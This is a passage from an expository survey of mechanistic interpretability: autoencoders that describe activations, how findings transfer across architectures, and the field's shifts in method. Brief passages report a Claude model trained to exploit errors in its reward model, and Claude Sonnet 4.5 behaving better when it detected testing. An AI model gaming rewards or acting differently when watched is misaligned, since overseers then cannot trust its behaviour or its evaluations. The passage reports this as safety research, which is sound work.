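The first stage accounts for about 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and the second raises this to 60–80%. The reward does not require the description to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the first stage, the reconstructions improved while the text became nonsense.

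The finished descriptions are useful but unreliable. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the descriptions mentioned "rabbit" before the model wrote the word. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. But the descriptions also contain false details. For example, a description of a text about a royal dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. Themes that recur across the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more trustworthy.

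A high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee insight into the model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studied a variant that reads 12 neighbouring activations at once and accounts for about 80% of the variance. Its descriptions copied an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the original text, compared with fewer than three for the ordinary version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of text, with no description, accounted for 64% of the variance. Much of this variant's score may therefore come from repeating the input.

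How much has to be retrained depends on the size of the change. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an existing autoencoder works on lightly fine-tuned descendants of its model with little loss. A model with a new architecture needs a new pair of copies and both stages of training. For Gemma-3-27B, the second stage alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. Using the tool also takes a lot of compute, since it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every position of a 4,208-token chain of thought, at one layer, would take 2.1 million tokens.

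In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write passages that strongly activate a given direction, rather than describe it. Anyone can check the passages by running them through the original model. The researchers asked a language model to identify the concept behind each of 334 steering vectors from ten options. The model chose correctly 95.8% of the time with their passages, 92.8% with a natural language autoencoder, 85.3% with the Jacobian lens and 61.4% with the best matches from ten million tokens of ordinary text. Picking from ten options is much easier than naming a concept unaided, so these figures are useful mainly for comparing the methods. The tool has to be trained separately for each model.

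### Can agents redo the old studies?

If software could repeat earlier studies on each new model, the loss of the old results would matter less. Researchers have automated labelling most widely. One language model labels a feature and another tests the label. This needs only activations and text, so it works on any architecture, including the diffusion models. In November 2026, Neuronpedia (2026), a public site for exploring model internals, announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community. The number of explanations is little evidence of their accuracy, however. In one test on gpt-oss-20b, about half of the positive predictions from labels for the model's experts were wrong.

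Searching for circuits is harder to move between architectures. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used reinforcement learning to train a program that removes connections from GPT-2 small until only a circuit remains. Khadka trained it on variants of three behaviours, including the indirect-object task, and tested it on seven others. The measure of success was

f = 1 − KL(circuit) / KL(everything cut)

where KL is the divergence from the full model's predictions. A circuit that matches the model perfectly scores 1. After a little further training on each new behaviour, the program found circuits of 290 to 700 connections that scored between 0.89 and 0.995. Even without that extra training, its circuits contained 42 of the 44 components that earlier researchers had identified. But Khadka acknowledges that an ordinary search for each behaviour still finds smaller circuits at lower cost, and the program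 doesn't explain what any component does.

It also couldn't run on a mixture-of-experts model without changes. Its description of a connection has categories for attention heads, feed-forward blocks, inputs and outputs, but none for routers or experts. It uses attribution patching to narrow GPT-2's 32,000 connections to 3,000, but attribution patching gives poor estimates when a change makes the router pick different experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 18 million possible connections between experts in different layers, not counting attention heads.

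An agent that designs its own experiments could in principle notice such problems and change the method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in the model that scored its answers. With a natural language autoencoder, the agent could find the root cause of the model's behavior without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But a natural language autoencoder trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model didn't reveal the root cause, so investigators of a new model would have to find a suitable layer first.

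*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) bears more directly on repeating old work. It tested an agent on circuit analysis for six tasks that human researchers had already studied, including factual recall, and compared the agent's explanations with theirs. The paper argues that agreement with experts is a flawed test of such agents. An agent may also have read the published answer during training, in which case agreement would show little about its ability to investigate.

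None of these tests required an agent to adapt a study from one architecture to another. To apply the original patching procedure for the indirect-object circuit to Qwen3-30B-A3B, an agent would have to know to repeat each patch with routing held fixed, because the results alone wouldn't show that the experts had changed. A researcher also couldn't check the agent's answer against an expert analysis, because none would exist for the new model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* proposes an early alternative that scores an analysis by the functional similarity of components, without using a human explanation as a reference.

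## Whether understanding accumulates from one shift to the next

Rebuilding tools after every shift sets researchers back much less if they keep most of what they have learned. The shifts described so far are too recent to show whether that knowledge lasts over the long run, but an earlier and larger change has a longer record. Around 2021, researchers who had been tracing circuits in networks that classify images began to trace them in transformers that write text.

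### From image networks to transformers

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. It is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every place in the picture. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) studied its neurons and weights one at a time. The paper claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks. The third claim is called the *universality hypothesis*.

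"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" supports its claims about features and circuits with detailed cases. One family of neurons detects curves, and each neuron in it prefers a different orientation. The weights that link an early curve detector to a later one form a five-by-five grid, and the positive weights trace out the curve. To check their understanding of the algorithm, the researchers set the weights by hand, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. Other neurons were harder to explain because they responded to several unrelated things. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them combines 25 possible connections, which can't be examined separately.

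Universality had much weaker support. Researchers had found curve detectors in four image networks, along with neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture. Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. They wrote that if universality were true in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it were mostly false, they would have to study a handful of important models and "hope they stop changing every year". It might also be partly true, so that some lessons transfer and researchers have to learn others from scratch.

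In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) still aimed to read algorithms off the weights, but transformers forced them to change their method. A weight in InceptionV1 links a neuron to one in the next layer, whereas any layer in a transformer can pass information to any later layer through the residual stream. If the earlier layer writes with a matrix W_O and the later one reads with W_I, the connection between them is the product W_I W_O. The model doesn't store this product, so a researcher has to compute it.

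For a transformer with a single attention layer and no feed-forward block, multiplying everything out gives

logits at position i = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ W_U W_OVʰ W_E tⱼ

Here tⱼ identifies the token at position j, W_E turns it into a vector, and W_U is the output layer. Aʰᵢⱼ is head h's attention from position i to position j, and W_OVʰ is the product of that head's output and value matrices. The first term depends only on the current token and captures patterns such as "Obama" often following "Barack". Each head adds its own term. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, W_U W_OVʰ W_E is a table of 2.5 billion entries that shows how attending to any token affects the score of any other. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads by extending this expansion to two layers.

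The method covered much less of the model than the earlier work had. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks, which hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They had found few neurons they could interpret, so they set aside the neuron, the unit that had worked best in InceptionV1.

The general principles, including features as directions, circuits and superposition, survived the move from image models to language models. Some methods did too, such as looking at the examples that activate a neuron most. Researchers had also been generating images that activate a chosen neuron by gradually adjusting the pixels, but this method didn't carry over because words can't be adjusted gradually. Particular findings such as curve detectors didn't carry over either, because text models don't process images.

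### Three views of what lasts

The bleakest conclusion this record supports is that shifts keep forcing the field to start over. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which announced a change of strategy in December 2025, comes closest to stating this. The team writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter, because these involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. A companion post adds that most methods implicitly study single forward passes and do not generalise to reasoning models.

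The best argument for this view is that findings can lose relevance while remaining true. An account of how GPT-2 small picks one name is as correct as it was in 2022, but it can stop being useful if the behaviour that worries people now unfolds over thousands of tokens. The team only partly holds this view, however. It also reports that interpretability researchers' skills and tools transfer well to new problems, and it recommends topics that have stayed relevant for years across architectures, such as superposition.

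A more hopeful view, one of the intermediate possibilities that Olah and colleagues described, is that principles and methods accumulate while particular findings go out of date. In its favour, induction heads turned up in much larger transformers than the ones where Elhage and colleagues found them, and a transformer's features matched those of a Mamba model almost as well as those of a second transformer. But a principle can last only because it is vague. If researchers have no agreed definition of a feature, no result from a new architecture can easily refute the claim that features are directions.

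Others think that researchers' changes of mind matter more than changes in the models. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a series of promising methods that later disappointed. In one case, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. In another, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, but those components explained the task less well when its format changed slightly. The model did not change in either case. The article attributes these results to the complexity of neural networks, which it argues rules out short mechanistic explanations.

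That argument proves less about accumulation than it seems to, because the article, though sceptical of mechanistic explanation, recommends *representation engineering*, which detects and controls behaviour using patterns of activity across many neurons. Steering vectors, a leading example, are one of the methods that have lasted best, and have worked with little change on recurrent, mixture-of-experts and multimodal models.

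### Why two large teams changed course

Google DeepMind's stated reasons help show how much of the trouble comes from shifts in architecture and training. The team had aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely but was disappointed with its own and others' progress. Newer models had also made some safety problems possible to study directly. The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which at first misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's alignment tests because it could often tell it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They had computed the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

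Nanda's (2025) talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes what his team learned from a year spent mainly on sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders were good at suggesting what might be going on in a model when researchers had no hypothesis. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simple probes and steering vectors did better. The team learned little while improving reconstruction scores, and much more once it asked what the autoencoders could be used for. It now tests its work on *proxy tasks*, measurable problems that stand in for a larger goal, and tries the simplest method first.

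In explaining why complete reverse-engineering still looks remote, the team lists five obstacles:

- superposition, especially across layers;
- the growing dependence on sampled text, long interactions and tools;
- reconstruction errors in dictionaries that show no sign of going away;
- self-repair, in which other components take over from those a researcher removes;
- the cost of models designed to be interpretable.

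Of these obstacles, only the dependence on sampled text and tools comes from a shift in architecture or training. The others would remain even if every model were still dense and answered in a single pass. This supports the view that the field's own difficulties matter more than the shifts do, at least for the most ambitious goal.

Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team has turned from its long-term aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitoring its text may catch less, and monitoring its activations becomes more urgent. A shift in models can therefore increase the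 value of studying internals even as it makes old findings less useful.

The pragmatic turn's effect on how understanding accumulates is hard to predict. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, argues that when interpretability has to beat methods that ignore the model's internals, work survives by winning on the metric, whether or not it produces understanding. Projects built around the quirks of one current model could also go out of date quickly. On the other hand, the approach favours probes and steering, which carry over well. Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights and wants part of the field to pursue it, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it.

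### Does the field have a paradigm?

Some of this disagreement has been a debate about Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. In Kuhn's account, a mature science has a *paradigm*, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards. Researchers use it to solve puzzles until unexplained results accumulate and cause a crisis, and then a new paradigm replaces it. A field that has not yet settled on a paradigm is pre-paradigmatic. In 2020, Olah and colleagues thought interpretability looked pre-paradigmatic because researchers did not agree on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results.

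*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a forum post based on a talk at Google DeepMind, disagrees. It argues that the field took nearly all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and earlier research on neural networks. In 1959, neuroscientists were already looking for the stimuli that most excite a neuron, and they disable parts of a brain much as interpretability researchers ablate parts of a model. Barez and colleagues similarly connect sparse autoencoders to work on sparse coding from the 1990s, and circuit discovery to studies from the same decade that extracted simple state machines from recurrent networks.

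If that is right, the basic ideas have already carried over from brains to artificial networks, which differ from each other more than any two language models do. But reusing concepts and methods doesn't provide knowledge of how a new system works. For example, research on the visual cortex did not explain how GPT-2 completes a sentence.

The post divides the field's history into two waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that single neurons often have understandable roles, until polysemantic neurons caused a crisis. The second began in 2022 with detailed work on superposition, and sparse dictionaries became its main tool. The post describes a new crisis starting in 2025. Researchers still lack a satisfactory definition of a feature, larger dictionaries split features into smaller ones without reaching a natural end, and results on practical tasks are mixed. None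 of the problems it lists depends on mixture-of-experts layers, long inputs or reasoning.

This is good evidence that the field's own revisions drive its history, but some doubt remains because the first wave ended just as researchers moved from image networks to transformers. The new models may have sped up the change in method. The post also acknowledges that the field could fairly be called pre-paradigmatic if treated as a branch of machine learning.

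The most exact of these ideas may be the hardest to apply to new architectures. The expansion in the 2021 framework follows from the transformer's equations, so it makes definite predictions, but it has to change when a developer adds a gate or replaces attention with a recurrence. Superposition is much less exact but applies to almost any network. The post itself proposes *parameter decomposition*, which is meant to be both exact and general. It writes all of a network's parameters as a sum of simple parts, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. Every architecture has parameters, so the idea should apply widely, though in 2025 the methods did not yet scale to large models.

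### Three explanations of the same small networks

A case where the models stayed the same helps distinguish shifts from ordinary revision. Researchers have repeatedly explained small networks that learn *group operations*. A group is a set of actions that one can combine and undo, such as turns of a clock hand or ways of shuffling five cards. The network receives two actions, a and b, and must output the single action c that has the same effect as both together.

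In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does this for the numbers on a clock face with p positions. In effect it gives each possible answer c the score

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

summed over a few frequencies k. Take 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock, where the answer is 2. With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour 3 scores 0.87, which is a narrow margin. Adding k = 5 gives 2 another point and takes 0.87 away from 3, so the totals are 2 and 0.

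Later that year, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the explanation to other groups. A *representation* ρ replaces each action with a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the actions. They proposed that networks compute

score(c) = trace(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. When c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace possible. For a clock, the matrices are rotations and the formula reduces to the cosines above. Chughtai and colleagues also treated this as a test of universality and got a mixed answer. The networks all seemed to use the same family of algorithms, but which representations a network learned depended on its random starting point.

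Stander and colleagues then studied networks trained on the same task with shuffles of five and six items, and reached a different conclusion. They found that the networks sort the shuffles into blocks known as *cosets*. For example, the 120 shuffles of five items fall into five blocks of 24, according to where the first item ends up. If a network works out which block contains the answer under enough different sortings, only one answer is possible.

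The two explanations are easy to confuse because the first card's final position can be written exactly using a constant and the entries of one four-by-four representation. Both explanations therefore predict that those entries will appear in the activations.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues gave a more complete account that partly united the two. They also tested explanations more strictly, by turning them into mathematical proofs of the network's accuracy that take less computing than trying every input. For shuffles of five items, their proof ran about three times faster than checking every case and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not prove any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

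In about two years, researchers twice revised their account of some of the simplest networks they study, and no new architecture prompted either revision. Someone who compared the 2023 explanation of one network with a 2024 explanation of a newer one might have attributed the whole difference to the newer design. Still, the revisions seem to have added to earlier understanding more than they replaced it. The cosine formula is still a special case of the trace formula, and the latest account builds on both of its predecessors.

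### The return to individual neurons

A larger example comes from language models, where researchers spent years developing sparse autoencoders because they believed single neurons were too polysemantic to study. In 2026, several groups challenged that belief. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with feed-forward neurons as with sparse autoencoder features, and they used the neurons to trace circuits.

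The most sweeping version came in October from Cammarata, one of the researchers who had studied InceptionV1. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and other researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. He says flaws in InceptionV1's architecture overloaded its later layers, and weak tools made those layers look even harder to interpret. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata finds 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

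Changes that engineers made to help deep networks learn also happened to make the networks easier to interpret. This complicates the usual picture of shifts, in which researchers lose some understanding with each new design. The return to neurons also involved some shift, since some of the networks themselves changed.

A cleaner comparison comes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a dense model that Meta released in July 2024, when work on sparse autoencoders was at its height. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates its neurons and what those neurons write to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 activates on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These topics are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, so it has a single function when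 judged by what it writes. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

That figure measures something narrower than whether neurons are monosemantic. A neuron always writes the same vector, multiplied by its activation, so the consistency of its output is partly built into the architecture. To explain why the model wrote "John", a researcher still has to find out which of the two contexts activated the neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. They also report that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

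Researchers disagree about how far the result extends to larger models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts on each token, the model's loss rose by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 35 times as many neurons, so it needs about 20 times as many on each token. Whether models get easier to interpret as they grow therefore depends on whether the share of neurons or the number matters more.

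All the models in these tests are open. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the techniques work on those labs' undisclosed architectures, though it seems reasonable to expect some of the work to transfer.

Researchers have returned to studying neurons, as they did in 2020, but methods developed since then have made neurons workable as a unit of analysis. Shone and Dunlap read what neurons write using the Jacobian lens, which did not exist until July 2026, and use automated descriptions of what activates each neuron. In the intervening years, researchers also put effort into dictionaries that may turn out to have been unnecessary for many purposes, and no change in the models led them to do so.

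### A simple model of carry-over

A little arithmetic shows what is at stake between these views. The model below is only an illustration, and it treats knowledge about model internals as a single quantity, which it isn't. Suppose researchers learn g units of knowledge a year, a shift arrives every T years, and a share r of everything known survives each shift. If Sₙ is the stock of knowledge just before shift n, then

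Sₙ₊₁ = r Sₙ + gT

The stock stops growing when each shift destroys exactly as much as researchers learned since the last one. Setting Sₙ₊₁ and Sₙ both equal to S gives S = rS + gT, so

S = gT / (1 − r)

Suppose researchers learn 10 units a year, start from nothing, and face a shift every two years, so gT is 20.

| Share that survives | Before the 1st shift | Before the 2nd | Before the 3rd | Before the 5th | Ceiling |
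|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| r = 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 35 | 38.75 | 40 |
| r = 0.8 | 20 | 36 | 48.8 | 67.2 | 100 |

With r = 0, researchers never know more than they can learn in two years. This limit is twice as high at r = 0.5 and five times as high at r = 0.8. At r = 0.8, however, it takes 11 shifts, or 22 years, to get within 10% of the limit.

Automating research raises the ceiling only if it speeds up the study of models more than it speeds up changes to them. If it speeds up the changes more, the ceiling falls. Suppose automated tools make interpretability research five times faster, so that g rises to 50. If AI also speeds up the development of new architectures and training methods fivefold, T falls from 2 years to 0.4. The product gT is still 20, so the ceiling is unchanged, although researchers reach it five times sooner.

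Researchers can also partly control r by choosing what to work on. Suppose that cataloguing circuits in current models yields 20 units of understanding between shifts, half of which survive each shift, while developing general methods yields only 12 units, of which 80% survive. The total then levels off at 40 units for cataloguing and 60 for general methods, but general methods don't pull ahead until the fifth shift, which is ten years away. Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years and puts particular value on the next two to five. On that timescale, cataloguing circuits can be the better choice even though more of the results go out of date.

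The same formula can include knowledge lost when researchers revise their own conclusions. If a share q of older knowledge survives these revisions between shifts, r becomes rq. With r = 0.8 and q = 0.8, the ceiling drops from 100 to about 56. Both kinds of loss affect the formula in the same way, so a fall in the stock of knowledge can't by itself show which kind caused it.

### How to measure the share that survives

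Nobody has measured r. The comparison with Mamba comes closest because it included a second transformer as a control, but it measured how similar the features were, not what share of published findings would hold in both designs.

A direct measurement would start with a random sample of findings published before a shift. Famous results would be a poor sample because researchers have already checked them more than most. For each finding, researchers would write down in advance what counts as a successful replication, then try to replicate it in the original model, a different dense model from the same period, and a model built after the shift. Failures in the original model would show how many findings were wrong from the start, and additional failures in the other dense model would show how many don't transfer even without a shift.

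Suppose that of 100 findings, 80 hold up in the original model, 60 in the other dense model and 45 in a mixture-of-experts model. A better estimate of r is 45/60, or 0.75, rather than 45/100, because 40 of the findings would have failed in another dense model too. In the illustration above, an r of 0.75 gives a ceiling of 80 units, compared with about 36 for an r of 0.45. Methods and general principles would need their own samples, since they probably survive at different rates from findings.

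The main obstacle to replication is time, because a research team can take months to trace a single circuit. Software agents could make hundreds of replications feasible, but researchers would first have to show that the agents can adapt an experiment to a new architecture. Counting findings also gives the discovery of induction heads the same weight as a minor result about one neuron, and weighting them by importance would require deciding which ones still matter for the models people use now.
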